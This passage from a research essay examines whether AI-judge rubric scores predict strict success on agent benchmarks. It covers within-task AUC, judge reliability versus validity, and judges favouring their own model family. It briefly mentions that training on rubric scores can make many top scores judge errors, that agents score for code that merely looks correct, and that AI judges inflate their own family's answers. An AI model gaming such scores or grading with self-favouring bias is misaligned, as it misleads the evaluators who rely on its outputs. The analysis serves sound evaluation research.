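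Reward models can distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same task well. Tao and colleagues calculated a separate AUC for each mixed group of right and wrong answers to the same mathematics problem. The mean was 0.79 and the median 0.92, and about 80% of groups were above 0.7. In *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026), the mean within-problem AUC was 0.865 for coding but only 0.597 for mathematics. For at least a quarter of the mathematics problems, the reward model ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than the reverse.

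The gap between the two results for mathematics, 0.79 and 0.597, is almost as large as some of the gaps between pooled and within-task figures above. The within-task signal is therefore not always weak, but a good result with one reward model and one set of problems is weak evidence of how well a different model or set would do.

### Choosing between patches for the same problem

The patch study directly tests rubrics within a task, because Raghavendra and colleagues used the scores to choose one of the 16 patches for each problem. If the scores reflected only the problem's difficulty, all 16 patches would tie, and the choice would succeed as often as a random one.

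For Qwen3-32B, choosing a patch at random solved 22.6% of the problems, and choosing the patch with the highest rubric score solved 40.6%. A perfect choice would have solved 51.4%, so choosing by rubric score gave a little over 60% of the possible improvement. For Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, it raised the share solved from 39.6% to 54.2%, which is 56% of the possible improvement given a maximum of 65.6%.

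Neither task difficulty nor differences in model ability can explain these gains, because each comparison is among 16 patches that the same model wrote for the same problem. But the rubric accounts for only part of the gains. When the same judge gave each of Qwen3-32B's patches one overall score without a rubric, the highest-scoring patch for each problem was correct 37.1% of the time.

The test also uses only the top patch for each problem, so it doesn't provide a within-task AUC. A score could reliably identify the best patch and still rank the others badly.

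### The SpatialBench-Long test

Diks and colleagues checked whether differences in task difficulty explained the link between rubric scores and success on SpatialBench-Long. They centred the scores by subtracting each task's average rubric score from the score of every attempt at that task, and did the same with a measure of success. A centred score shows how far an attempt was above or below the average for its task. In the first example above, centring would turn every score into zero and the apparent link would disappear.

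On SpatialBench-Long, centring hardly changed the correlation, which was 0.361 before (95% confidence interval 0.074 to 0.573) and 0.340 after (0.149 to 0.510). Diks and colleagues concluded that higher-scoring attempts were more likely to succeed even among attempts at the same task. In Landesberg's study, however, the correlation fell by more than 40% after centring.

The change may be small because every SpatialBench-Long task has its own rubric. A task's average score depends on how demanding that rubric is, as well as on how hard the task is. If hard tasks don't consistently have lower average scores, difficulty will add little to the correlation.

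The result is good evidence against difficulty as the main explanation for that correlation. But it is limited by how the study measured success and which attempts it compared.

#### The measure of success

The correlations of 0.361 and 0.340 use what Diks and colleagues call the "replicate pass rate", not the strict outcome. Judging by the name, this is the share of a model's three attempts at a task that passed, so one pass in three would give 0.33.

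The published numbers do not fit that definition. Diks and colleagues report a value above zero for 275 of 714 attempts. But their counts of the tasks each model passed at least once add up to only 27 model-task pairs for the eleven models whose attempts the judges scored. With three attempts per pair, at most 81 attempts could have a pass rate above zero. Including the runs in other harnesses, which the judges did not score, would raise that limit only to 120.

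The measure therefore probably includes credit for partly correct final answers. The methods section supports this, because it describes checkers that calculated component scores where available, as well as a pass or fail, and it calls the centred quantity a "verifiable score", not a pass rate. In the lung tumour task, for example, an answer with six of the seven gene-activity programs right could earn most of the credit and still fail.

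If this reading is right, the test shows that attempts with higher rubric scores tended to produce answers closer to correct. This is useful because a fixed check, rather than a judge, assessed the answers. But it does not show that rubric scores predict strict passes within a task. An agent that gets six programs right may be no more likely to get all seven right than one that gets four.

Measuring the outcome with partial credit would also explain why the correlation was 0.36 here but only 0.24 with the strict outcome. Partial credit varies among failed attempts, so the rubric score can correlate with differences that the strict outcome doesn't record.

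#### Differences between models

Centring scores by task removes differences between tasks but leaves differences between models. On the same task, a stronger model may earn more rubric points and reach better answers. The centred scores would then correlate with success even if the judges could not tell a model's good attempts from its bad ones.

An agent's ability alone can produce a fairly high AUC. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) analysed the results of 497 agents on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks. They estimated each agent's ability and each task's difficulty, and predicted success from the difference. The AUC was 0.937 with both estimates, and 0.715 when they gave every task the same difficulty.

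Their agents date from 2023 to 2026 and vary far more in ability than the eleven models on SpatialBench-Long, which each passed between one and eight of their 72 attempts. With those pass counts, a score based only on which model made the attempt could have an AUC of at most 0.63 for strict passes. That is too low to explain the pooled 0.79 by itself, but high enough to affect a within-task comparison.

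Differences between models could also weaken the correlation. In the harness whose attempts the judges scored, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 each passed eight attempts, but Gemini's average rubric score was 46.5% and GPT-5.5's was about 63%.

The replicate pass rate makes this limit more serious. According to one plot's caption, it is the pass rate for a group of attempts by one model at one task. If all three attempts in a group share the same value, the measure cannot show which attempts were better. The centred correlation would then reflect only differences between models, so a rubric could produce it even if it ranked each model's own attempts at random.

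### Same model, same task, many repeats

Comparing the scores of passing and failing attempts by one model at one task, using the strict outcome to define a pass, would settle this question. Task difficulty and model ability are the same for every attempt, so if passes still score higher than fails, the judge must be responding to the attempts themselves.

SpatialBench-Long has very few comparisons of this kind. The published pass counts imply that all three attempts passed in seven of the 27 combinations of model and task with at least one pass. The other 20 each contain both passes and fails and supply two pass–fail pairs, for a total of 40 pairs out of about 35,000. Even if the scores were unrelated to success, an AUC averaged over 20 such groups could easily fall between about 0.32 and 0.68.

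scBench-Long has about 65 groups with mixed results, because it tested more combinations of model and harness and more of the attempts passed. The corresponding range is about 0.40 to 0.60, so its existing scores could reveal a strong within-group signal.

More repeats would help most where a model sometimes succeeds. Running the 20 mixed combinations on SpatialBench-Long 30 times each would take 600 new attempts, fewer than the 792 the judges have already scored. If about a third of the new attempts passed, the range of within-task AUC expected by chance would narrow to about 0.45 to 0.55, and even an AUC of 0.6 would be clearly outside it.

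## Why do very high scores say more than middling ones?

When a task succeeds only if every part is right, a score near the top of the scale leaves little room for a serious mistake. A middling score usually means something important went wrong, so the attempt is likely to fail whether it scored 50% or 70%. On SpatialBench-Long, Diks and colleagues found that 34.2% of attempts in the top tenth by rubric score passed, compared with 5.9% of all attempts. Across the middle tenths, the pass rate showed no clear trend.

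### The top tenth and the rest

The highest-scoring attempts passed 34.2% of the time, nearly six times the base rate. But anyone who accepted all of them as correct would still be wrong about two times in three.

Each tenth contains about 79 attempts, so 34.2% corresponds to 27 passes, more than half of the 47 passes among all judged attempts. The other 20 passes came from the remaining attempts, about 713 in total, a pass rate of 2.8%.

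With so few passes outside the top tenth, the irregular pass rates in the middle are only weak evidence that middling scores are uninformative. The other nine tenths share twenty passes, an average of just over two each. If those passes were scattered at random, typically about one of the nine tenths would have none, and there would be about an even chance that at least one had five or more. Pass rates would then range from 0% to 6% even if the score made no difference, and a small upward trend would be hard to see.

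The AUC gives a better idea of how much the lower scores contribute. Suppose someone discarded the scores and kept only a note of whether each attempt was in the top tenth. About 57% of passes and 7% of fails would be in that group, which gives:

AUC = 0.5 + (0.57 − 0.07) ÷ 2 = 0.75

The full scores had an AUC of 0.79, so most of their ability to rank attempts comes from the top tenth.

On scBench-Long, the top tenth is also much better than the rest, but the lower scores contribute more. Diks and colleagues found that 47 of the 106 attempts in the top tenth passed.

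| | SpatialBench-Long | scBench-Long |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate in the top tenth | 34% (27 of 79) | 44% (47 of 106) |
| Pass rate elsewhere | 2.8% (20 of 713) | 8.1% (78 of 962) |
| AUC using only membership of the top tenth | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| AUC using the full score | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Approximate AUC outside the top tenth | 0.60 | 0.69 |

The last row follows from the others if we assume that scores within the top tenth don't separate passes from fails. On scBench-Long, an AUC of 0.69 with 78 passes is not compatible with chance, so lower scores carried some information. They may have done so on SpatialBench-Long too, although its AUC of 0.60 is compatible with chance because there were only 20 passes.

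These results pool the tasks within each benchmark, so some of the pattern may reflect task difficulty. Each SpatialBench-Long task had 33 judged attempts, so three easy tasks could supply more than enough high-scoring attempts to fill the top tenth.

### A worked example with ten criteria

Suppose an attempt succeeds exactly when it meets ten criteria, and the rubric lists only those ten. If the judge never made a mistake, a score of ten would mean success and any lower score would mean failure.

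Real judges make mistakes. Suppose this one gets each criterion wrong 5% of the time, whether or not the attempt met it, and its mistakes are independent. Suppose also that of 10,000 attempts, 600 truly meet all ten criteria, 1,000 meet nine, 1,200 meet eight, 1,300 meet seven, and the rest meet fewer.

An attempt that truly meets all ten gets a perfect score only if the judge makes ten correct decisions in a row:

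0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

About 359 of the 600 successful attempts therefore score ten. Another 189 score nine and 45 score eight. An attempt that truly meets nine criteria can score ten only if the judge wrongly credits the missing one and makes no other mistake:

0.05 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.032

That happens to about 32 of the 1,000 attempts that meet nine. The judge gives 614 of them a nine. Repeating the calculation for the other groups gives these numbers of attempts:

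| Judge's score | Truly meet ten | Truly meet nine | Truly meet eight | Truly meet seven | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 359 | 32 | 2 | 0 | 91% |
| 9 | 189 | 614 | 76 | 7 | 21% |
| 8 | 45 | 287 | 750 | 125 | 4% |

At a score of seven, the chance of success is about 0.5%. Attempts that truly meet six or fewer criteria barely change these figures, because the judge would have to make several mistakes in their favour.

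Dropping from ten to nine lowers the chance of success by 70 percentage points. Dropping from eight to seven lowers it by only about three, because an attempt that scores eight already has almost no chance of success. Most attempts that score nine really do meet only nine criteria, because such attempts are more common than complete successes and the judge scores most of them correctly.

With a less accurate judge, the chance of success falls less steeply as the score drops. If the judge got 10% of criteria wrong, the chances of success at ten, nine and eight would be 82%, 32% and 10%. Perfect scores would be less reliable, and nines and eights would include more successful attempts that the judge had wrongly marked down. These figures also depend on the mix of attempts, and training a model on the score can lead to many of the highest scores being the judge's mistakes.

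### When the rubric leaves something out

Suppose success also requires a decision the rubric doesn't mention, and 60% of attempts get it right, whatever their score. Each chance of success in the example is then multiplied by 0.6, which makes it 55% at a score of ten, 13% at nine and 2% at eight.

A better judge could do little about this, because even one that never made a mistake would raise the chance of success at a score of ten only to 60%. The developers would have to add the missing decision to the rubric to raise it further.

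In the example, the top tenth of the 10,000 attempts would be the 393 that scored ten and 607 of those that scored nine. About 49% of them would succeed, or 29% with the missing decision. The 34.2% on SpatialBench-Long lies between these figures. Its top tenth probably also mixes perfect scores with slightly lower ones, since it would begin at a score of about 80% if the scores followed a bell curve.

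But the example does not match SpatialBench-Long well in other respects. Successful attempts in the example would average 95% on the rubric, whereas the real ones averaged 72.2%. About 81% of the example's successes would be in the top tenth, compared with 57% on SpatialBench-Long. Some SpatialBench-Long agents evidently reached the right answer even though the judges thought they had missed important decisions. These agents may have found another valid method or guessed well, or the judges may have overlooked correct work. Such passes can occur at almost any score, so they would keep the pass rate low but above zero through the middle of the scale.

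Results from *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a phone, suggest that a rubric can cover nearly everything an attempt needs to pass. Its 133 tasks have between four and thirteen criteria each. The share of attempts that met every criterion was within about 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points of the pass rate, which was based on a separate overall verdict. A language model judged both the criteria and the overall verdict, so both figures could contain the same mistakes. Similar totals also don't show that the attempts that met every criterion were the same ones that received a passing verdict.

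### How high-scoring attempts failed

The 75 SpatialBench-Long attempts that Diks and colleagues read by hand show what can go wrong after a mostly sound analysis. The team chose them to cover a range of cases, including passes, failures with high rubric scores, passes with low ones and attempts on which the judges disagreed. The sample therefore can't show how common each kind of failure is across the benchmark.

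They sorted the attempts into seven groups, two of which had high rubric scores. In one, the agent did most of the work and then chose the wrong final target. In the other, the answer contained some of the right components but left others out, used a name that the checker did not accept, or included a plausible wrong option. The other five groups had deeper problems:

- 12 attempts missed important information about the samples or skipped a basic check, most clearly in the optic nerve tasks, where the developers had swapped some labels on purpose
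- 10 grouped the data by the wrong variable, for example by gene activity when the task called for lineage
- 6 used an unsuitable spatial method, such as pooling coordinates from separate tissue sections
- 6 relied on general biological knowledge or hints in the list of possible answers instead of analysing the data
- 3 broke down in computation or data handling

These five groups account for 37 attempts, which leaves at most 38 failures in the two high-scoring groups.

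An attempt can score high despite a wrong final choice, even when the rubric grades that choice. If the five decisions on the lung tumour rubric had equal weight, an agent that got only the last one wrong would score 80%, which is higher than the average for attempts that passed.

Two tasks from scBench-Long show how an agent can do useful analysis and still draw the wrong conclusion. In one, the agent had to decide whether a single family of molecular signals dominated communication between human and monkey cells in embryos that contained both. Agents often counted the signals and named the largest group, but the data contained many signals in both directions and no family clearly dominated. Only 2 of 50 attempts passed.

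The other task compared melanoma cells that were attached to immune cells with melanoma cells on their own. Agents often found plausible differences in gene activity and then treated them as evidence of cause and effect. The researchers had sampled the cells after attachment, so the data could not show whether the differences came before or after contact. No combination of model and harness passed. A rubric that gave most of its points for finding the differences would score such attempts highly.

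### Equal scores can hide different failures

On a rubric with ten equally weighted criteria, an attempt can score ten in only one way, nine in ten ways, and five in 252 ways. Two attempts that both score five could have failed for entirely different reasons, and one might need a small correction while the other needs a new analysis.

Agents with different strengths can get the same average score. In *SA-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce research papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored 0.208 on the same paper using the same agent software. That score is the average of four component scores, which were 0.382, 0.225, 0.143 and 0.083 for Claude and 0.279, 0.138, 0.250 and 0.167 for DeepSeek. Claude did better on the first two components and DeepSeek on the last two.

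High totals leave less room for failed criteria. An attempt that misses two of ten equally weighted criteria can score at most 80%. *EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday digital work, counts a task as passed if the overall score is at least 85% and no rubric component scores below 3. When its developers removed the minimum for each component, the pass rate rose only from 31.72% to 32.06%. Five more runs passed, so about 1% of the runs that reached 85% had a component below 3.

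A gain in the middle of the scale raises the average score but may not add any passes. On *EverydayBench*, GPT-6 Sol running in Qwen Code ranked seventeenth by average score but eighth by pass rate.

Pooling tasks makes middling scores even harder to interpret, because 60% on one rubric may represent much more progress than 60% on another. *FrontierChallenge* (2026), a test of scientific work with 97 tasks, describes its average score as a summary of partial completion, not a scale comparable across tasks. Its main measure is the share of tasks with a score of at least 99.9 out of 100. The 0.1-point allowance covers rounding and slight variation between three runs of the judge.

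### Points for the easier parts

A criterion that almost every attempt meets is little help in predicting success. Suppose that every passing attempt loads the data correctly, and so do 95% of failing ones. With a base pass rate of 5.9%, an attempt that loads the data correctly has only a 6.2% chance of passing. Now suppose that 90% of passing attempts and 10% of failing ones choose the right comparison. An attempt that does so has a 36% chance of passing. If the two criteria have equal weight, they add the same amount to the score.

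Missing the easy criterion is much more informative than meeting it, because in this example no attempt that fails to load the data can pass. Easy criteria can therefore help identify attempts at the bottom of the scale that cannot pass, but they do little to separate attempts in the middle, where almost all have met them.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) measured how unevenly agents can collect points. Agents had to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and were graded with rubrics written together with an original author of each paper. Each criterion tests whether the code contains a correct implementation, whether it ran, or whether its results match the paper.

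Replication means matching the original results, so a rubric could have included only criteria about results. Starace and colleagues added the other criteria to give agents credit for partial progress. Of the 8,316 criteria, 3,674 concern writing code, 4,076 concern running it and only 566 concern the results, although the criteria are not weighted equally.

| | Writing code | Running it | Matching results | Overall score |
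|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 21.0% |
| o1, made to use its full time | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 24.4% |
| o1, with 36 hours | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| Best human attempts, three papers | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% | 41.4% |

OpenAI's o1 earned nearly a quarter of the available credit while matching essentially none of the results. Its score mostly shows that it could write code that looked correct to the judge. The human participants, who had or were pursuing PhDs in machine learning, also earned far more points for code than for results.

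A cheaper version of the benchmark grades only the code, without running it. Starace and colleagues describe the correlation between o1's scores on this version and on the full benchmark as weak (0.48). The correlation is partly due to overlap, because the full score includes the same kind of code criteria.

The models in that study are now old. Current ones show a similar but smaller gap. In *PAPERBENCHX*, Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested ten agent configurations on 93 published experiments in fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics. They reran every submission from scratch before grading it. The agents averaged 62.7% for setting up the scientific model, 61.8% for running it and 42.9% for producing results that supported the original paper's claim. On a task about coupling light into an optical chip, GPT-6 Astra got full credit for running the experiment but only 41.9% for the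 results.

The average overall score was 49.3%, but only 8.6% of attempts scored above 90%, the threshold for a full reproduction.

### When middling scores can be informative

Middling scores can be more informative if a task has ordered steps and each one is necessary for the next. A score of six out of ten can then only mean that the agent completed the first six steps and stopped. With ten unordered criteria, an agent can score six in 210 ways.

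The score can also help predict whether an unfinished attempt will succeed. If each remaining step has a 90% chance of working, an agent that has completed three of ten steps has a 48% chance of finishing, and one that has completed seven has a 73% chance. An attempt that stopped at step seven has failed, but its score still shows how much further a later attempt would have to get.

The order of the steps also reveals some of the judge's mistakes. If step eight is impossible without step five, a judge that credits step eight but not step five must be wrong about at least one.

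These benefits largely disappear if the last step is much harder than the others. Suppose the first nine steps each have a 90% chance of succeeding but the tenth has a 5% chance. An agent that has completed seven steps then has a 4% chance of success, compared with 3% for one that has completed three. Final-decision failures on SpatialBench-Long could have this effect, since an agent can complete most of the analysis and still be unlikely to choose the right answer.

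The *PAPERBENCHX* results suggest that progress through ordered stages helps to predict success, but not very strongly. Of 930 attempts, 304 scored at least 80% both for setting up the model and for running it. Wu and colleagues found that 53 of these (17.4%) were full reproductions, compared with 27 of the other 626 (4.3%). Attempts that did well in the early stages were about four times as likely to succeed, but most still didn't fully reproduce the paper.

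Even this comparison probably overstates how well the early stages predict full reproduction. An experiment counts as fully reproduced if its rubric score is above 90%, with no separate check, so points for the early stages are part of the outcome. Task difficulty also matters, since 71 of the 93 experiments were not fully reproduced by any configuration.

An evaluator needs to know which criteria depend on which to interpret a middling score as a position in a sequence. PaperBench lists each criterion after the ones it depends on, but its rubrics don't record exactly which ones those are. Starace and colleagues suggest adding a map of these dependencies.

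The steps in many tasks don't form a single sequence. *Interlock* (Hao, He et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that books the right flight but doesn't update the traveller's schedule and budget. Both updates depend on the booking but not on each other, so a score showing that one update is missing wouldn't show which one.

Another way to give middling scores a clearer meaning is to award no points unless an attempt meets every critical criterion, as the benchmark Mind2Web 2 does. A middling score then means that the attempt met all the critical criteria but missed some lesser ones. However, many more attempts score zero under this rule, and *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for editing presentations, rejects it for that reason. In one of the paper's examples, an agent added a required circle to a diagram but put it in the wrong place and didn't update the rest of the diagram. The attempt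 got partial credit under PPT-Eval's method but would have scored zero under Mind2Web 2's rule.

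## Can scores be compared between models and judges?

The judges on SpatialBench-Long gave very similar scores to the same attempt, so it matters little which of them graded it. Scores are harder to compare between models. After Diks and colleagues adjusted for the task and the result, one model's attempts still averaged 26.8 points below the expected score, and another's averaged 11.6 points above it. A higher average rubric score is therefore weak evidence that one model succeeds more often than another from a different developer.

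### Agreement between judges is not accuracy

A measurement is reliable if repeating it, for instance with a different judge, gives the same result, and valid if it tracks what its users care about, in this case success. A judge that gave every attempt 50% would be perfectly reliable, but its scores couldn't distinguish successes from failures. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) uses the same extreme case to argue that high agreement shows only stability. The seven judges in that study scored 0.945 for stability but 0.319 for responding to changes in the quality they were grading.

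On SpatialBench-Long, the average correlation between two judges was 0.93, and their scores for the same attempt differed by 6.2 points on average. Their mean score had a correlation of only 0.24 with passing. Rare success accounts for part of that low figure, but disagreement between judges accounts for almost none of it. If their disagreements are independent, the average of four such judges has a reliability of:

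(4 × 0.93) ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.93) ≈ 0.98

Adding more similar judges would raise the correlation with passing from 0.240 to at most about 0.242. More judges can't correct a mistake they all make or add a decision the rubric leaves out.

The 0.93 also includes many easy comparisons, such as a thorough attempt against one that barely started. When one model repeated a task, its scores typically varied by 8.7 points, while the judges' scores for a single attempt varied by 5.3. These figures imply that judges' scores correlate at only about 0.7 across one model's repeated attempts at the same task.

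*ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu et al., 2026) scored how well agents worked on 320 tasks in areas such as finance, travel and law. Four judges from three developers had an average correlation of 0.81, well below that on SpatialBench-Long. But the scores separated successful from failed attempts about as well as they did on SpatialBench-Long. The two groups' scores differed by 0.945 standard deviations, which would give an AUC of about 0.75 if scores were normally distributed, compared with 0.79 on SpatialBench-Long. The comparison is rough because ClawTrack's measure of success relies partly on a model's judgment.

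Percentage agreement can be even more misleading than a correlation. If attempts meet 90% of criteria, two judges that each mark criteria as "met" at random 90% of the time will agree on 82% of them. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges with human experts who had chosen the better of two answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge on this test, matched 84.9% of the experts' choices, but its Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.511.

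AI judges may also agree with each other because they share habits that human experts don't have. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of human rights cases, three AI judges agreed with each other far more than three human annotators did, but they did not agree closely with the humans.

### Differences that the results don't explain

To test whether rubric scores depended on the model, Diks and colleagues predicted each attempt's score from its task, how much of its final answer was correct, and whether it passed. They subtracted the predicted score from the actual score and averaged the differences for each model. An attempt predicted to score 50% that scored 60% would have a difference of +10 points.

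The averages ranged from −26.8 to +11.6 points, a spread of 38.4 points. This is wider than the 26.4-point gap between passing and failing attempts, so scores can differ more between models than between passes and failures.

Six models that ran in the same harness, Pi, show the mismatch:

| Model | Passes out of 72 | Average rubric score | Average turns per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | about 63% | 28 |
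| GPT-5.4 | 4 | about 63% | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | about 60% | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | about 56% | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | about 56% | 37 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8 | 46.5% | 61 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash passed eight of its 72 attempts and GPT-5.4 passed four of 72, but Gemini's average rubric score was about 16 points lower. The difference in passes could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that Gemini was better. The difference in scores is too large to be chance, because run-to-run variation would typically shift it by only about 1.5 points. Something systematic made GPT-5.4's attempts score higher without producing more passes.

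### Judges and their own model families

The four judges were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, all of which were also among the models tested. Their developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, also made the models that received the highest scores. No judge came from the developers of Gemini, Grok or Kimi.

A judge may score its own model family highly simply because that family's answers are better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Who Judges Matters*, using four families of open-weight models. When they compared a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families, the result had a correlation of 0.95 with how good each family's answers were. They therefore kept the family under test fixed and changed the judge. Every family did better with a judge from its own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, even though no judge graded its own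 answers.

SpatialBench-Long allows this test for OpenAI and Anthropic, because judges from both developers scored both developers' models. All four judges ranked the models in broadly the same order, which is some evidence that neither developer's judges strongly favour its own models. The test can't be done for Gemini because there was no Google judge. If GPT and Claude judges both favour a style that GPT and Claude models share, they will agree with each other and still underrate Gemini.

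*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) estimates how much AI judges favor their own answers. On yes/no rubrics for medical conversations, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of judges did, after adjusting for its general strictness. A small Gemma model gave itself nearly 11 extra points, while the Llama models showed no strong preference for their own answers. Even with clear criteria, most judges were more likely to mark a failed test as passed when the code was their own than when an unrelated model had written it.

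Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from doctors and then grade all the answers without seeing which model wrote them. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher, out of eight, than the other judges did. The effect on scores was less consistent. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, yet ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers, so it evidently graded harshly but still favoured its own work. Averaging over all eight judges cancels out differences in strictness and leaves a bonus of 0.17 points for a judge's own answers, or 3.4 on a scale of 100.

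Judges' preference for their own model family also appears in longer exchanges. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) tested agents handling customer complaints, and each of the four judges gave its largest advantage to agents from its own family.

A 4-point bonus would explain about a quarter of the gap between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. These studies did not test long scientific tasks, where family preference could be stronger, but it would have to be about four times as strong to explain the whole gap.

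Judges may favour answers from their own model family partly because the text is familiar. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to the judge, and adjusting for this reduced their estimate of family preference by 61%. Pombal and colleagues found a weaker link with predictability and a stronger one with a judge's ability to recognise its own output.

### Other reasons for the gap

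GPT-5.4 may have earned its higher score by doing better analysis. Gemini models often grouped the data wrongly or mishandled it before reaching the final decision. Diks and colleagues adjusted for the final answer but not for the quality of the earlier work, so some of the remaining score difference may reflect real differences in that quality, which a rubric for the earlier work should detect.

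Answer length may also affect scores. Ansari and colleagues found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 0.59 points on the 0-to-5 scale, even among answers to the same question. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested AI-written research reports and found correlations of 0.24 to 0.28 between length and rubric score for two of three systems. Longer reports may score higher because they cover more criteria.

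Tests that separate length from content give mixed results. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), at least three of five judges preferred answers padded with extra words, while Claude slightly preferred the originals. Norman and colleagues found almost no relation between length and verdict when their 21 judges chose between two answers. On SpatialBench-Long, Gemini 3.5 Flash took more turns than any other model in Pi, so a simple bonus for long attempts can't explain its low score. However, the number of turns is only a rough guide to how much text the judges read.

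The rubrics may also favor one way of working, so an agent that found another valid route would lose points. The same concern applies to ClawTrack, where Claude Opus 4.8 generated most of the rubrics from examples by human experts and was also the default judge. Replacing the judge would not remove a bias in the rubrics. Wu and colleagues argue that agreement between judges from different developers shows that the rubrics determine the scores rather than the judges' own leanings, but those judges all used the same rubrics.

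Finally, some target answers may be wrong, so a model could fail despite a sound analysis and a valid conclusion. Diks and colleagues say that Gemini 3.5 Flash's combination of many passes and low scores suggests weaknesses in either their rubrics or their target answers.

### Yes/no criteria and partial marks

Rubrics also differ in how they treat partly met criteria. Sharma and colleagues compared three judges with human experts on reports from three AI research systems. Each verdict was "satisfied", "partially satisfied" or "not satisfied". They then repeated the comparison, counting "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied".

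The judge's agreement with the experts, measured by macro F1, was 0.72 to 0.76 with yes/no verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 when a partial mark was included. Macro F1 scores agreement on each type of verdict and averages the results, with 1 for a perfect match.

These figures exaggerate the difference, because agreeing by chance is easier with two options than with three. If all verdicts were equally common, random guessing would produce agreement of about 0.50 with two options and 0.33 with three. On that assumption, the judges' agreement was about half of the way from chance to perfect with yes/no verdicts, and about a third of the way when they could also give a partial mark.

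Merging "partially satisfied" with "not satisfied" turned a disagreement into an agreement whenever an expert chose the first and the judge chose the second, so the improvement doesn't mean that the judges graded more accurately. Judges and experts used the partial mark inconsistently. The judges in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) were stricter than human experts about whether a criterion was met, probably because the two groups also treated partly met criteria differently.

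Removing the partial mark lowered every system's score but didn't change the order:

| System | With partial marks | Yes/no only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 67.7% | 61.5% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 66.4% | 59.7% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 56.6% | 48.7% |

Comparing one system's score with partial marks to another's score without them can easily rank the systems in the wrong order. OpenAI's 66.4% with partial marks is higher than Gemini's 61.5% without them, but Gemini scored higher than OpenAI under both rules.

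A grading scale with fewer options does not always improve agreement between judges and humans. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that agreement was highest on a 0–5 scale and lowest on a 0–10 scale.

### When finer criteria help

Dividing a broad question into many specific ones does not automatically bring judges closer to experts. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, tested this on 45 research reports, each graded by two experts. Five judge models graded the same reports with increasingly detailed instructions. The last column uses Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance:

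| Instructions to the judge | Correlation with experts | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|
| Give an overall grade | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Grade broad dimensions | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Grade 101 specific items | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Add expert guidance for each task | 0.73 | 0.55 |

With broad dimensions, the judges agreed less with each other but slightly more with the experts (0.66, compared with 0.64 for specific items). That difference is much smaller than the variation between judges, so the extra detail didn't improve agreement with the experts, but there isn't enough evidence to say it reduced it.

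The guidance gave the judges checkable statements of what a good report on each topic should contain, which they might not otherwise have known. The 101 items were the same for every report, so they could cover whether the analysis was sound but not what a sound analysis of that particular topic would include. SpatialBench-Long's rubrics list the important decisions for each task, so they are closer to the version with guidance.

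Rewording the rubric alone seems less useful. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying the rubrics without using human grades made judges agree more with each other but not with humans. Sharma and colleagues found that adding short examples to the criteria raised agreement with experts by 1 to 3 points on yes/no verdicts, while having a language model expand the criteria lowered it by about 20.

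*Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges detected errors more accurately when they graded individual steps or parts of an answer instead of the whole. Grading each rubric dimension separately helped only some judges, so splitting up the answer may help more than splitting up the criteria.

### Which comparisons are safe

The safest comparison is between two versions of the same agent, with the same tasks, rubrics and judges. On a full run of SpatialBench-Long, a difference of more than about 3 points would exceed the usual run-to-run variation. It could still reflect a change in style, especially if developers trained the new version on rubric scores.

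Strict pass/fail outcomes are better than rubric scores for ranking models from different developers, but rubric scores can suggest which parts of the work the models differ on. To treat a gap in rubric scores as a difference in quality, evaluators would need judges from other model families or experts who don't know which model made each attempt. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of judges from five families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

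Judges can rank attempts in the same order but disagree about which ones pass. With a typical difference of 6 points, an attempt that gets 82% from one judge may get 76% from another and miss an 80% cut-off. An evaluator who replaces the judge therefore needs to regrade the old attempts or set a new cut-off.

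## When score and outcome disagree, which one is wrong?

Either the score or the outcome can be wrong. The AUCs and correlations in the earlier sections were all calculated as if the strict outcome were correct, but checkers reject some correct work and accept some wrong work. Raghavendra and colleagues examined software patches that passed their tests but had low rubric scores, and found that 54% of the failed criteria reflected substantive concerns and 46% reflected faults in the rubric.

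Many studies assume the automatic checker is accurate. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) analysed 9,876 customer-service attempts to find cases where the agent failed but ended as though it had succeeded. It searched only the 1,730 attempts that failed the automatic check, because it counted every pass as having completed the task "by construction".

### Four combinations of score and outcome

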